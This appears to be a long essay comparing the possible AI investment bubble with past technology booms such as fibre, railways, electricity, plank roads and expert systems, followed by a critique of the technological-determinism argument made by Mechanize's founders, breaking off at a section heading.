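In June 2001 only 5 per cent of the optical fibre in the ground was in use, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Traffic had to grow twentyfold to fill the rest, which would have taken a little over four years if it doubled every year. It took longer because engineers had learned to send many colours of light down one fibre at once, so companies could meet much of the new demand by upgrading the fibres already in use. Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* describes how this method, wavelength-division multiplexing, developed almost in step with the internet's growth in the 1990s.

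The 5 per cent figure also exaggerates the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than the fibre that goes into it, so it makes sense to lay many spare fibres while the ground is open. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* finds that companies did not build too many long-distance routes. The excess lay in swaps and leases, which let several companies each count the same cable as part of their own network. There was more duplication in cities. A telecoms consultant in Washington told Gerena, a writer for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that companies were laying fibre next to what others had put there a month earlier. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on trenches. The long-distance cables stood empty in large part because many homes and offices had no fast connection to them.

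*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces the telecom boom to new technology and new rules for the industry, which together made forecasts of demand very uncertain and ultimately very wrong. *Seeing Double* (O'Trakoun, 2025) reports that the industry had tremendous overcapacity in the short run but that demand eventually caught up, so the investment did not go to waste. That was true for the public, but many of those who had paid for the investment had sold out or gone bankrupt by then.

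Some internet companies kept growing through the crash, while others closed. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between late 1999 and the autumn of 2001, yet its sales rose from $1.6 billion in 1999 to $3.1 billion in 2001. Webvan, an online grocer, closed in 2001, and its customers returned to shopping at supermarkets.

### Why a bankrupt line keeps running

Suppose a railway cost 100 to build. It collects 10 a year in fares and spends 6 on coal, staff and repairs, which leaves 4. A 4 per cent return is poor, but the money spent on tunnels and track is a sunk cost, meaning that no later decision can recover it. The owner would receive nothing by closing the line, so the trains keep running.

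Now suppose the company borrowed 80 of the 100 at 6 per cent. It owes 4.8 a year in interest but has only 4 to pay it with, so it goes bankrupt, even though every train earns more than it costs to run. The lenders take the line and sell it. A buyer who wants a 10 per cent return will pay 40 for a line that makes 4 a year. The lenders get back half of their 80, and the shareholders lose all 20 they put in. The buyer owns a sound business, and the trains may run as before under a new name.

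Economists also welcome the sale because it can lead to improvements that the old debts prevented. Suppose new engines costing 10 would bring in an extra 1.5 a year, a return of 15 per cent. Before the bankruptcy, nobody would pay for them, because the old lenders have first claim on the railway's income. They would take 4.8 of the 5.5 the railway would then earn, leaving 0.7, a return of only 7 per cent on the new money. The buyer owes the old lenders nothing, so it gets the full 15 per cent.

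The low resale price doesn't lower fares by itself. If a fare cut would bring in more money for the new owner, it would have done so for the first owner too, whatever the line had cost. Fares fall mainly when a boom has left two lines between the same towns, because each company would rather carry a passenger for slightly more than the cost of the journey than lose that passenger to the other line. Competition lowered the price of sending data over half-empty cables in the same way.

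Another such line would cost 100, and investors want 10 a year from it. The existing line earns only 4, so nobody will build another for a long time. If those earnings grow by 10 per cent a year, they will take about ten years to reach 10. Real recoveries took roughly that long. Receipts per mile on British railways took eleven years to return to their 1845 level, and American railway companies held back from building for about six years after 1873. A crash therefore hurts firms that sell rails, engines or cable much more than people who use the finished network.

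Global Crossing, a telecoms company that had laid fibre under the Atlantic and the Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5 per cent of it for $250 million, valuing the whole company at about $400 million. PBS's *Boom and Bust* shows an auction of everything from fax machines to internet equipment at Winstar, a smaller bankrupt company that had provided fast connections. Two or three years earlier, manufacturers could not make such equipment fast enough to meet demand.

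A low purchase price can't always keep a business running. If fares in the invented example fell to 7, the line would earn 1 a year and be worth 10 to the buyer. If the land and rails could be sold for 15, the buyer would tear up the line. If fares fell below 6, the trains would stop at once. Webvan was in that last position at any purchase price, because its warehouses and vans cost more to run than it collected from shoppers.

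The same test applies to AI. Someone would buy a bankrupt neocloud's data centre as long as customers paid more for its computing than the power and staff cost, though its chips would lose their value much sooner than railway track does. A chatbot that costs more to run than its users will pay would need higher prices, cheaper computing or an owner willing to cover its losses.

### How slowly electricity changed factories

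People could travel on a railway the day it opened, but electricity took decades to do much for industry. The most influential account of this delay comes from the economic historian Paul David. His *Computer and Dynamo* compared the computer to the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by 1990.

Steam-age factories took their power from a single large engine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned long iron shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, with leather belts connecting the shafts to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Workers had to place machines in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that put them out of production order. Owners built factories with several floors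 to keep the machines close to the engine.

Manufacturers first used electric motors in about 1883. They began by replacing the steam engine with a big motor and keeping all the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the work on the floor hardly changed. Later, owners divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. In the final stage, known as unit drive, each machine got its own motor.

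Unit drive was the most important change. With no shafts overhead, a factory could occupy a single storey with lighter walls, and its managers could arrange machines in the order the work required. They could also stop one department for alterations while the others kept running.

In 1899, some sixteen years after their first use, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove American factory machinery, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, Buteau's summary of David's work. David and Wright put the share at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. The delay was partly because power from central stations became cheap only in the 1910s. Owners also had little to gain from scrapping factories that still worked to save some coal. Sunk costs kept the old technology in use, just as they kept trains running after a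 crash. Many firms made the full change only when they built new plants in the 1920s.

The effect was then large. Total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) had grown by less than 1 per cent a year in American manufacturing for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, as one would expect if the cause was something nearly all of them used.

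Electricity was not the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to get more from each worker. David and Wright themselves reject a purely technological explanation.

People who invest in AI often cite this history when critics point to small gains so far. It does show that a slow start isn't proof of failure. Electricity had done little for factories by 1900, but that later changed. A slow start isn't evidence of success either, because many technologies that disappointed people for twenty years never met expectations.

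The delay is also a problem for shareholders. An investor who bought shares in electrical companies in the 1880s because motors would transform manufacturing would have been right, but would have waited about forty years to see it happen. Factories had nearly finished switching to electric motors when utility shares collapsed in 1929, which is one reason the collapse affected the factories so little.

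### Whether bubbles do good

Some writers go further and argue that society needs bubbles. The best-known version of this argument is the economist Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), which counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s and finds the same cycle in each. In the installation period, which lasts two or three decades, financiers back the new technology more and more recklessly and pay for more infrastructure than anyone yet needs. A crash follows, and then a turning point when governments write new rules. In the deployment period, businesses and households spread the technology through the economy, using what was built during the boom.

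The railways of the 1840s and the fibre of the 1990s fit this cycle well. Electricity fits less neatly, because its great effect on factories came before the crash of 1929. Perez can reply that this crash belongs to the later revolution of oil, cars and mass production, and that the electrical age had its own turning point in the 1890s. She may be right, but her scheme is hard to prove wrong when it allows this much choice over which crash belongs to which technology.

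In *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012), the venture capitalist and economist William Janeway argues that nobody can calculate the return on a truly new technology in advance, so investors who insist on a calculation will stay out. Governments can pay for the early research, and speculators, who care more about next year's share price than about profits in twenty years, will pay for the expensive stage of building. Janeway thinks bubbles do the least harm when they leave something useful behind and when banks have not lent the money.

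In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) explains another part of the theory, about who gains from an invention. If one person learned to turn lead into gold, others would soon copy the method and gold would become cheap. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American companies kept 3.7 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and the rest went to others, mostly consumers. An investment can therefore lose money for its backers and still be worthwhile for society. Suppose a project costs 100 and creates 1,000 of value. At Nordhaus's rate its owners would receive 37, so no sober investor would fund it, and it might get built only in a bubble.

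Critics of this view accept that Britain got its railways but doubt that it got the right ones. William Quinn, who wrote the history *Boom and Bust* with John Turner, told Harford that paying for railways through a bubble, while much of Europe used central planning, left Britain with a very inefficiently designed network that still causes problems. During the boom of the 1830s, the Edinburgh Review complained that two, three or four rival companies often started on the same route at the same time.

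Britain had about 20,000 miles of railway in 1914. The economic historian Mark Casson designed an alternative network that he argued would have met the same needs with 13,000. On that basis, Odlyzko (2016) describes the actual system as having about 50 per cent more track than it needed. At the late-1840s cost of about £35,000 a mile, the surplus 7,000 miles would have cost £245 million, about as much as investors had put into all British railways by 1850. Odlyzko's abstract for *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual* gives the possible savings in cost and mileage as 25 to 35 per cent, and traces much of the inefficiency to the 1830s and 1840s.

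Casson, however, knew with hindsight where the traffic would be in 1914. Railway planners in the 1840s expected most of their business to come from long journeys between big cities, but most of it was local. A government planner in 1845 would probably have made the same mistake and put the network in the wrong places. Casson's estimate is best read as the most that planning could have saved, and how much a real ministry would have saved is unknown.

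The supporters' best reply is that the mania got the lines built sooner, and the mileage figures give a rough idea of how much sooner. Companies added about 4,200 miles to the network between 1845 and 1850, compared with about 160 miles a year between 1840 and 1844 and about 380 a year in the 1850s. Those 4,200 miles would have taken 26 years at the slower pace and 11 at the faster one, so the mania brought the lines forward by between six and 21 years. The lower figure is probably closer, because a depression had slowed building in the early 1840s and the mania's own surplus slowed it in the 1850s. The value of having railways six years earlier depends on how well canals and coaches could have done the same work, which economists try to estimate as social savings.

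Britain's other railway booms turned out differently, which makes it harder still to generalise. Investors who held on through the boom of the 1830s earned more than they would have from government bonds, so by the strict definition it was not a bubble, although prices collapsed for a time. Their success encouraged the investors of 1845. According to Odlyzko, the boom of the 1860s involved about as much money as that of the 1840s but was considerably smaller relative to the economy. He told Harford that it was a disaster for investors and that it was debatable whether the public's gains outweighed the investors' losses.

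The railway crash hurt workers as well as shareholders. In 1847 railway companies employed about twice as many labourers as there were soldiers in the British Army, and most of that work soon disappeared. Between 1847 and 1850 railway spending fell by about 5 per cent of a year's national income. Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, says this drop pushed the economy into a nasty recession, although a bad harvest and a banking crisis in 1847 also contributed. By 1850 the British economy was prosperous again.

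America fared much worse after 1873, when the failure of a bank that had backed railroads set off runs on other banks, and the depression lasted for years. Quinn thinks that a bursting bubble has limited effects when banks have stayed out of it, as they largely did in the 1840s, and that the same may be true of AI. Odlyzko is less willing to compare AI with the railways. He told Harford that people in the 1840s at least understood how railways worked and what they were supposed to do.

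## Which past booms are fair comparisons for AI

When Odlyzko hesitates to compare AI with the railways, he is doubting a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge a new one. An insurer pricing a policy for a 19-year-old driver could use all drivers, drivers under 25, or people with the same model of car as the reference class. The driver belongs to all three, but each gives a different accident rate. AI likewise belongs to several classes, as a technology with an enormous buildout, a computing product, and a boom funded partly by debt.

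Most writers on AI compare it with three or four past booms. A writer in FA Magazine (2025) correctly notes that the rails, power grids and fibre all stayed in place after the busts. But people cite railways, electricity and the internet because they are well known, and they are well known because they lasted. A list chosen this way leaves out technologies that vanished, so it can't show how often that happens after a boom.

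### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of judging from the cases that lasted and forgetting those that vanished. To see how large it can be, suppose 100 technologies have a boom and people still use 60 of them a century later. If a lasting technology has a one-in-ten chance of becoming famous and a vanished one has a one-in-a-hundred chance, then on average 6 survivors and 0.4 failures will be famous. About 94 per cent of the famous technologies will have lasted, compared with 60 per cent of all 100.

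The same bias affects the class that banks prefer, general-purpose technologies. Dubach's *Every Bulge Bracket Bank Agrees on AI* reviews twelve research reports from large banks and finds that every bank put AI in this class. A speech published by the BIS groups AI with the steam engine, electricity, computing and the internet. But a technology counts as general-purpose only if it spreads through many industries and improves for decades, which nobody can check in the middle of a boom. Arguing that AI will last because it is a general-purpose technology is therefore close to circular. It would be more useful to know how many technologies looked this general when they were four years old, and how many of those lasted.

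### What the larger samples measure

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), by Alina and Sorin Sorescu and colleagues, goes beyond the famous cases and covers 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. The researchers tested whether shares in the firm that brought each innovation to market rose rapidly and then fell. They found bubbles in 37 cases, or 73 per cent, according to The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts*.

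The bubbles were bigger for innovations that were more radical, that the public noticed more at launch, and that other products could build on. INFORMS's publisher summary, *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), gives the smartphone and its apps as an example of the last trait. AI has all of these traits. But the firms' shares did better than expected from the start of the bubble to its end, so holding on through a bubble in this sample was often not disastrous.

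The sample has survivorship bias too, because people generally learn only afterwards which innovations were major. It also depends on which innovations the researchers counted as major. *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the project, used only 16.

Gildea's study starts from a list of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. About 200 of them had a boom that needed a physical buildout, and three in four of those booms ended in a bust. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 per cent within three years of their peak. Starting from a long list reduces survivorship bias but can't remove it, since some failures left no records.

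Warren and Gildea name two of the busts, British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. People kept cycling after the bicycle makers' shares collapsed. American utilities kept running their existing reactors but ordered almost no new ones. A count of busts does not distinguish between these two outcomes.

Deutsche Bank's analysts studied 19 technologies, from railways to semiconductors, and found three of their five warning signals in AI, according to Cailian Press's *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026). Over two years, the leading AI shares have doubled and have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50 per cent. Their price-to-earnings ratio, based on average earnings over ten years, is also more than 1.5 times its 20-year average. In earlier cycles with three signals, the median fall from peak to trough was 67 per cent after inflation.

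These signals overlap, because shares that have doubled have usually also beaten the market, and a doubled price raises any ratio of price to past earnings. Together they are closer to one piece of evidence, that prices rose steeply, than to three. The 67 per cent also rests on few cases, since only some of the 19 technologies can have had three signals. The analysts themselves, as quoted by Werther (2026) in *Achtung*, did not think history pointed to an imminent collapse.

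Analysts found that shares in earlier information technologies typically peaked relative to the market about 5.4 years after launch and had lost half of that lead by the tenth year, according to 中财网's *200年股市研究警示：AI投资黄金期2027或结束* (2026). If AI's launch is dated to ChatGPT's release, the peak would come in spring 2028, though that estimate is based on only seven technologies. The analysts add that even if share prices are at a late stage, that is no reason to think the technology will fail to change the economy.

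In 2025 The Economist compared the possible AI bubble with ten historical bubbles to estimate how much a crash would hurt the economy. Its journalists scored each bubble on what set it off, how much companies invested, how long the assets lasted and who bore the losses. Only three railway busts of the nineteenth century scored higher than AI. The journalists call the score rough and ready.

These researchers mostly measured share prices or economic damage. None of their headline figures is a count of how many technologies people were still using twenty years later. To get that number, someone would have to use old newspapers and prospectuses to list the technologies that excited investors at the time, then trace the use of each one, including the forgotten ones.

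### Plank roads

American wagon roads of the 1840s were mostly dirt, and rain turned them to mud. A plank road was a floor of thick boards on timber beams, and a horse could pull a much heavier load on it. The first in the United States opened near Syracuse, New York, in 1846. Within about ten years, more than 1,000 companies had built over 10,000 miles of plank road, including about 3,500 miles in New York State. *Responding to Relative Decline* (Majewski, Baer and Klein, 1993) links the New York boom to towns that canals and railroads had left behind. Local merchants and farmers bought shares partly to get a better road to market.

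Promoters of plank roads expected the boards to last eight years or more, but they generally lasted four or five. Suppose a mile of planks costs 1,000 and tolls bring in 250 a year after wages. If the planks last eight years, the company sets aside 125 a year to replace them and keeps the other 125. If they last four years, it must set aside all 250 and makes no profit.

Bankruptcy could not save a plank road the way it saved railways, because the buyer of a worn-out plank road got rotten wood and had to pay for new boards. In the 1850s, companies abandoned many of the roads or resurfaced them with gravel. People still used wagons, so the traffic continued on other surfaces.

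### Expert systems and Lisp machines

An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists, such as "if the order includes this disk drive, add that cable". The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check customers' orders. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. Programmers wrote many expert systems in Lisp, a language that ordinary computers ran slowly. Symbolics and a few other firms sold computers designed for it, called Lisp machines, often for tens of thousands of dollars each.

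The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987 because general-purpose workstations could run the same programs well enough for much less money. Existing machines still worked, but few people had a reason to buy another.

Expert systems lasted longer, but they were expensive to maintain. By 1987 XCON had more than 6,000 rules, and its engineers changed about half of them every year. Many companies gave up on such projects, while others kept the rules inside ordinary software. Tax programs still work much like this, though hardly anyone calls them AI.

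These two cases show that a technology can disappear despite a boom, but not how often this happens. Choosing comparisons by their outcome is a mistake, whether that means picking plank roads because they failed or railways because they lasted.

### AI compared with the earlier booms

A better use of these cases is to ask what made some of them last and then look for the same features in AI.

| Case | Life of the main assets | Cost of running them | Who bore the losses | Demand at the time of the crash | Substitutes |
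|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Decades | Well below fares | Shareholders | Growing, but thin on new lines | Canals and coaches, mostly slower |
| Electric utilities, 1929 | Decades | Fuel, at a falling cost per unit | Investors in holding companies | Most homes and factories | Gas and steam, mostly worse |
| Fibre, 2000 | Decades for cable, years for equipment | Low | Shareholders, lenders, equipment makers | Doubling yearly, but far below forecasts | Rival cables |
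| Plank roads, 1850s | Four or five years | Constant replacement of boards | Local shareholders | Steady local traffic | Gravel roads and railways |
| Expert systems and Lisp machines, 1987 | A few years | Specialists to rewrite rules | Investors and corporate customers | Narrow | Cheaper computers, ordinary software |
| AI, 2026 | Decades for buildings, disputed for chips | Power and computing for every answer | Shareholders, specialist lenders, pension funds, insurers | Large and growing | Cheaper AI models, people, ordinary software |

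Demand is where AI looks most like the technologies that survived their booms. In 2025 The Economist put the combined AI revenue of the leading Western companies at about $50 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone had annualized revenue of $68 billion. The market for expert systems was never more than a small fraction of that size, even adjusted for inflation.

Running costs make AI less secure than fibre. Once a cable is in place and the equipment is on, sending one more message costs almost nothing, but each answer from an AI model uses electricity and chip time. This matters most for free services, and less when companies pay for what they use at a price that covers the computing.

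The losses from an AI crash would fall on many people. The Economist thought that American banks were financing little of the boom directly, which lowers the risk of bank failures like those of 1873, but technology companies have borrowed much more since then. According to The Economist, shares made up about 30 per cent of American households' net worth in 2025, up from 26 per cent in early 2000, during the internet boom, and consumer spending rises or falls by about 14 cents for every dollar change in financial wealth. At that rate, a $10 trillion loss would cut household spending by $1.4 trillion.

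The size of the investment also matters to the comparison. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, reports a projection from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, that AI investment will average 3.22 per cent of GDP through 2032, compared with 2.24 per cent for American railroads. The Economist instead added up several years of spending, and got 3 to 4 per cent of GDP for American AI firms over four years and 15 to 20 per cent for British railways in the 1840s. Six years at the Brookings rate would add up to about 19 per cent, so AI investment so far looks small next to the British railway boom, but would be similar in size if the projection holds.

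Substitutes threaten individual companies more than they threaten AI, just as rival browsers ended Netscape's lead but not the web. A cheaper kind of processor could displace today's chips, as happened with Lisp machines. That would ruin the value of the existing chips, but users would probably notice only lower prices.

### How long AI chips stay useful

AI most resembles the plank roads in the lifespan of its chips, and estimates of that lifespan differ by a factor of two or more. Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, an accounting charge called depreciation. If a company buys $60 billion of servers, the charge is $10 billion a year over six years or $20 billion a year over three. A company earning $25 billion a year before this charge would report a profit of $15 billion with the six-year estimate and $5 billion with the three-year estimate. The company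 has spent the cash either way, but how long the servers actually last determines when it must spend the money again.

Microsoft and Alphabet began depreciating their servers over six years in 2022 and 2023. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened its estimate of server life to five and a half years, which it expected to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. Among cloud companies that specialize in AI, CoreWeave used six years and Nebius four.

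In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before 2008, argued that AI chips have a useful life of two to three years. He estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Those who defend longer estimates point to old chips that are still running. Google's Amin Vahdat said that month that the company's own seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were fully in use. CoreWeave's chief executive said customers had booked all its Nvidia chips from 2020.

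Both men were speaking for companies that gain from a long estimate, but the reports are plausible. An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, uses perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 11 cents an hour, and companies were renting these chips out for roughly $2 an hour in late 2025. The owner has no reason to switch off a chip that earns so much more than its electricity costs.

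The heavy use of old chips is evidence against the claim that they become useless after three years, but a chip can stay in use and still be a bad investment. Suppose one costs 100 and earns 35 in its first year after power and staff, and that its earnings then fall by 30 per cent a year as better chips arrive. It will have earned about 77 after three years and 103 after six, so its owner needs six years to recover the cost, before any interest.

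If a data centre can get no more power, and new chips do four times as much work with the same electricity, the owner may replace chips that still earn money, because new ones would earn more from the same power. But if local opposition keeps companies from building new data centres, computing will be scarcer and the rent on every chip will rise. The limits that voters backed in November 2026 could therefore shorten the life of chips or lengthen it.

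Only part of a data centre wears out quickly, as plank roads did, because its building, cooling systems and power connections last much longer than its chips. The Economist estimated that the average American technology firm's assets last nine years, compared with 15 for telecoms assets in the 1990s. Spread evenly, $100 of assets costs about $11 a year over nine years and about $7 a year over 15. The buyer of a bankrupt AI company would get a useful building, but would have to replace the chips much sooner than Global Crossing's buyers had to replace its cable.

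### How the forecast changes with the class

| Reference class | Forecast for share prices | Forecast for use |
|---|---|---|
| The booms behind railways, electricity and the internet | A crash in every case | Higher ten years later in every case |
| 51 major innovations (Sorescu and colleagues) | 73 per cent chance of a bubble | Not measured |
| About 200 buildout booms (Gildea) | 75 per cent chance of a bust, with a median fall of 58 per cent | Not measured |
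| Technologies with three warning signals (Deutsche Bank) | Median fall of 67 per cent | Not measured |
| Industries whose shares doubled in two years and far outran the market (Greenwood and colleagues) | 52 per cent chance of a fall of 40 per cent or more within two years | Not measured |
| Plank roads and expert systems | Most investors lose their money | That form disappears, and people meet the need in another way |

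The percentages measure different things, because the researchers defined a crash differently and followed booms for different lengths of time. By Gildea's figures, three in four buildout booms end in a bust and half of those busts involve a fall of more than 58 per cent, so roughly three in eight buildout booms end in a fall that large.

By 20 November 2026 Nvidia had fallen 47.5 per cent from its level of 6 October. A total fall of 58 per cent would require a further drop of 20 per cent from the November level, and a total fall of 67 per cent would require a further drop of 37 per cent. An investor's view in late November of how much of the crash was over would therefore have depended heavily on which past booms they chose for comparison, and on the assumption that one company behaves like a whole industry.

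Some researchers model how booms work instead of counting them. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, describe a market with three equations:

$$\dot{x} = bz - dx, \qquad \dot{y} = ry\left(1 - \frac{y}{u}\right) - \alpha xy, \qquad \dot{z} = \alpha xy - cz$$

Here $x$ is supply, $y$ is demand and $z$ is investment, and a dot means the rate of change. Investment adds to supply. Supply uses up demand, which grows back towards a ceiling $u$. Sales, the term $\alpha xy$, attract more investment. Because supply takes time to respond, companies can still be expanding after they have used up much of the demand. Sales then fall, investment falls too, and the cycle begins again once demand has recovered. When Roman and Bertolotti link many related technologies in the model, high investment can produce irregular booms and busts. They warn that AI could enter a new "winter", a period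 when funding and interest fall sharply.

They found the same pattern in 6.1 million sales between 2017 and 2021 of NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that people traded as collectibles. Sales reflect use more closely than share prices do, an advantage over most of the larger samples. But applying this result to AI assumes that NFTs are a fair comparison. Someone who has bought a digital picture may never want another, whereas a company that uses AI to write software needs it again the next day, so the model's fit to NFT sales is weak evidence about AI.

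Forecasts of use also depend on how narrowly one defines the technology. Steam locomotives have almost disappeared from regular service, but railways have not. 张's *人工智能70年* summarises a Deutsche Bank history of AI in which researchers moved from symbolic logic and expert systems to statistical methods, then to deep learning and today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The bank's strategist thinks language models may in turn give way to "world models", a newer approach. Expert systems are a fair comparison for whether people will still use language models in 2045, but computing as a whole is a better one for whether they will still use AI of any kind, because the use of computing has grown through every change of method.

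## The argument that technologies are inevitable

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and that human choices change it little. Forecasts drawn from past booms give percentages, while determinism would make the outcome closer to certain. If it is true, the record of busts and recoveries matters much less, because people would have built railways and the internet without any particular boom, and they will build AI without this one.

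Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the strongest recent version of this argument in *The future of AI is already written*. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it.

### The Mechanize argument

Barnett and colleagues note that every invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. They call this web of dependencies the tech tree, and they claim that people usually make an invention soon after it becomes possible. Their main evidence is that several people often make the same invention independently at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the aluminium smelting process that the industry still uses. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank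 Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines a month apart in 1937. The founders of Mechanize see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that the computing power needed for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, became available only in about 2020.

Societies that had no contact with each other also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, cotton cloth, money, tax officials and a hereditary nobility, although they and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

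They argue that governments could restrain nuclear power because people could burn coal or gas instead, but that no government can hold back a technology that has no substitute and gives its users a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage. Their examples include nuclear weapons and strong encryption. The American government tried to restrict encryption in the 1990s and failed. They don't count human cloning as an exception because it would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage.

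They class AI that replaces workers as unstoppable because a machine could in principle do any task. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They argue that a country that refused such machines would fall far behind the rest, so people can choose only whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

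### Earlier versions of the idea

Scholars have reached this conclusion independently many times, which, as Merton (1963) pointed out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, makes it a hypothesis "confirmed by its own history". The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber proposed it in 1917. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, photography, the telegraph and the telephone. They suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once people had railways and electric motors.

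Merton, also a sociologist, called such cases multiples. He thought a discovery became "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools had accumulated and enough investigators were paying attention to the problem. Having the tools does not guarantee that attention. In a 1961 article quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he went further and argued that all discoveries are in principle multiples. On this view, most discoveries appear to have a single author only because everyone else stops work or never publishes after one person announces the result.

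There is good evidence that different researchers reach the same results independently. *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) cites a 1974 survey of 1,718 American academic scientists, in which 46 per cent said another researcher had anticipated their work once or twice, and a further 16 per cent said this had happened three times or more.

Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill a society with industrial capitalists. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended part of this claim in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He thought that technologies of production arrive in a fixed order because people in every age are limited by what they know and what they can make. Hero of Alexandria built a toy steam engine in the ancient world, but a useful one needed large iron cylinders made with reasonable accuracy, and James Watt still had trouble fitting the piston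 to the cylinder in the eighteenth century.

Heilbroner drew more cautious conclusions than the founders of Mechanize. He accepted that governments and markets steer invention. For example, engineers introduced interchangeable parts in France and then in England, but the system took hold in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He also thought determinism was mainly a problem of one historical period, in which markets spread new machines quickly and the public has few means of controlling them. On this account, technology seems to run by itself partly because of how people have organised their economies, which they could change.

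### What lists of simultaneous inventions leave out

Some of the matching discoveries listed in Ogburn and Thomas's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* were made decades apart. One entry on the geometry of parallel lines pairs work from 1733 with work from 1840. Another pairs Immanuel Kant's 1755 theory of how the solar system formed with Pierre-Simon Laplace's from 1796. Gregor Mendel worked out some basic laws of heredity in 1865, and three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. A determinist would expect the rediscovery, but biology went without the laws for 35 years after it had become possible to discover them.

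People who made the same discovery or invention at about the same time were often less independent than they seem. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, but Bell had written to his parents in 1874 that he and Gray were in a race. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. Even Hall and Héroult, who knew nothing of each other's work, had learned their chemistry from the same European tradition. When two such people find the same answer, it is strong evidence that others in that tradition would have found it, but weaker evidence that anyone would have found it if the tradition had developed differently.

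A more serious problem is that a list of multiples, by design, leaves out inventions that only one person made and inventions that nobody made. The patent figures that Kelly cites have the same weakness. In 70 per cent of one sample of priority disputes, both sides could prove they had a working model within a year of each other, but people dispute priority only when they have invented much the same thing at much the same time.

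Statistics offers a way to estimate what is missing. According to Kelly, the psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists into 1,546 cases and found that the numbers of discoveries with two, three or more discoverers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern of rare chance events. If each possible discovery has $m$ independent discoverers on average in a given period, the share with exactly $k$ discoverers is

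$$P(k) = \frac{m^k e^{-m}}{k!}$$

Nobody can count the discoveries that no one made, but the formula gives their share once $m$ is known. To estimate $m$, we can use the formula's implication that cases with three discoverers should be $m/3$ times as common as cases with two. Merton's collection of 264 multiples contained 179 with two discoverers and 51 with three, so $m$ is about 3 × 51 ÷ 179, or 0.85. At that average, 43 per cent of possible discoveries would have no discoverer in the period, 36 per cent would have one and 21 per cent would have several. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made a similar calculation in 1963 with an average of one, which leaves 37 per cent undiscovered.

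Kelly takes Simonton's curve as a sign that discoverers are almost interchangeable. That may be true, but the curve also implies that people regularly miss discoveries they could have made.

A determinist has two good replies. First, somebody may make a missed discovery in the next period, so the 43 per cent may only be delayed. Second, if Merton was right that scientists abandon work when a rival publishes, the lists contain too few multiples and the true average is higher. With an average of three, only 5 per cent of discoveries would go unmade and 80 per cent would have more than one discoverer. Simonton also found that the gap between the earliest and last discovery in a set had shrunk over the centuries. The claim that others will soon make an invention is therefore strongest in crowded, well-funded modern fields, and AI is one of the most crowded ever. Potter's *How Common Is Multiple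 Invention?* gives an example from a closely related technology, the integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959.

### How far isolated societies converged

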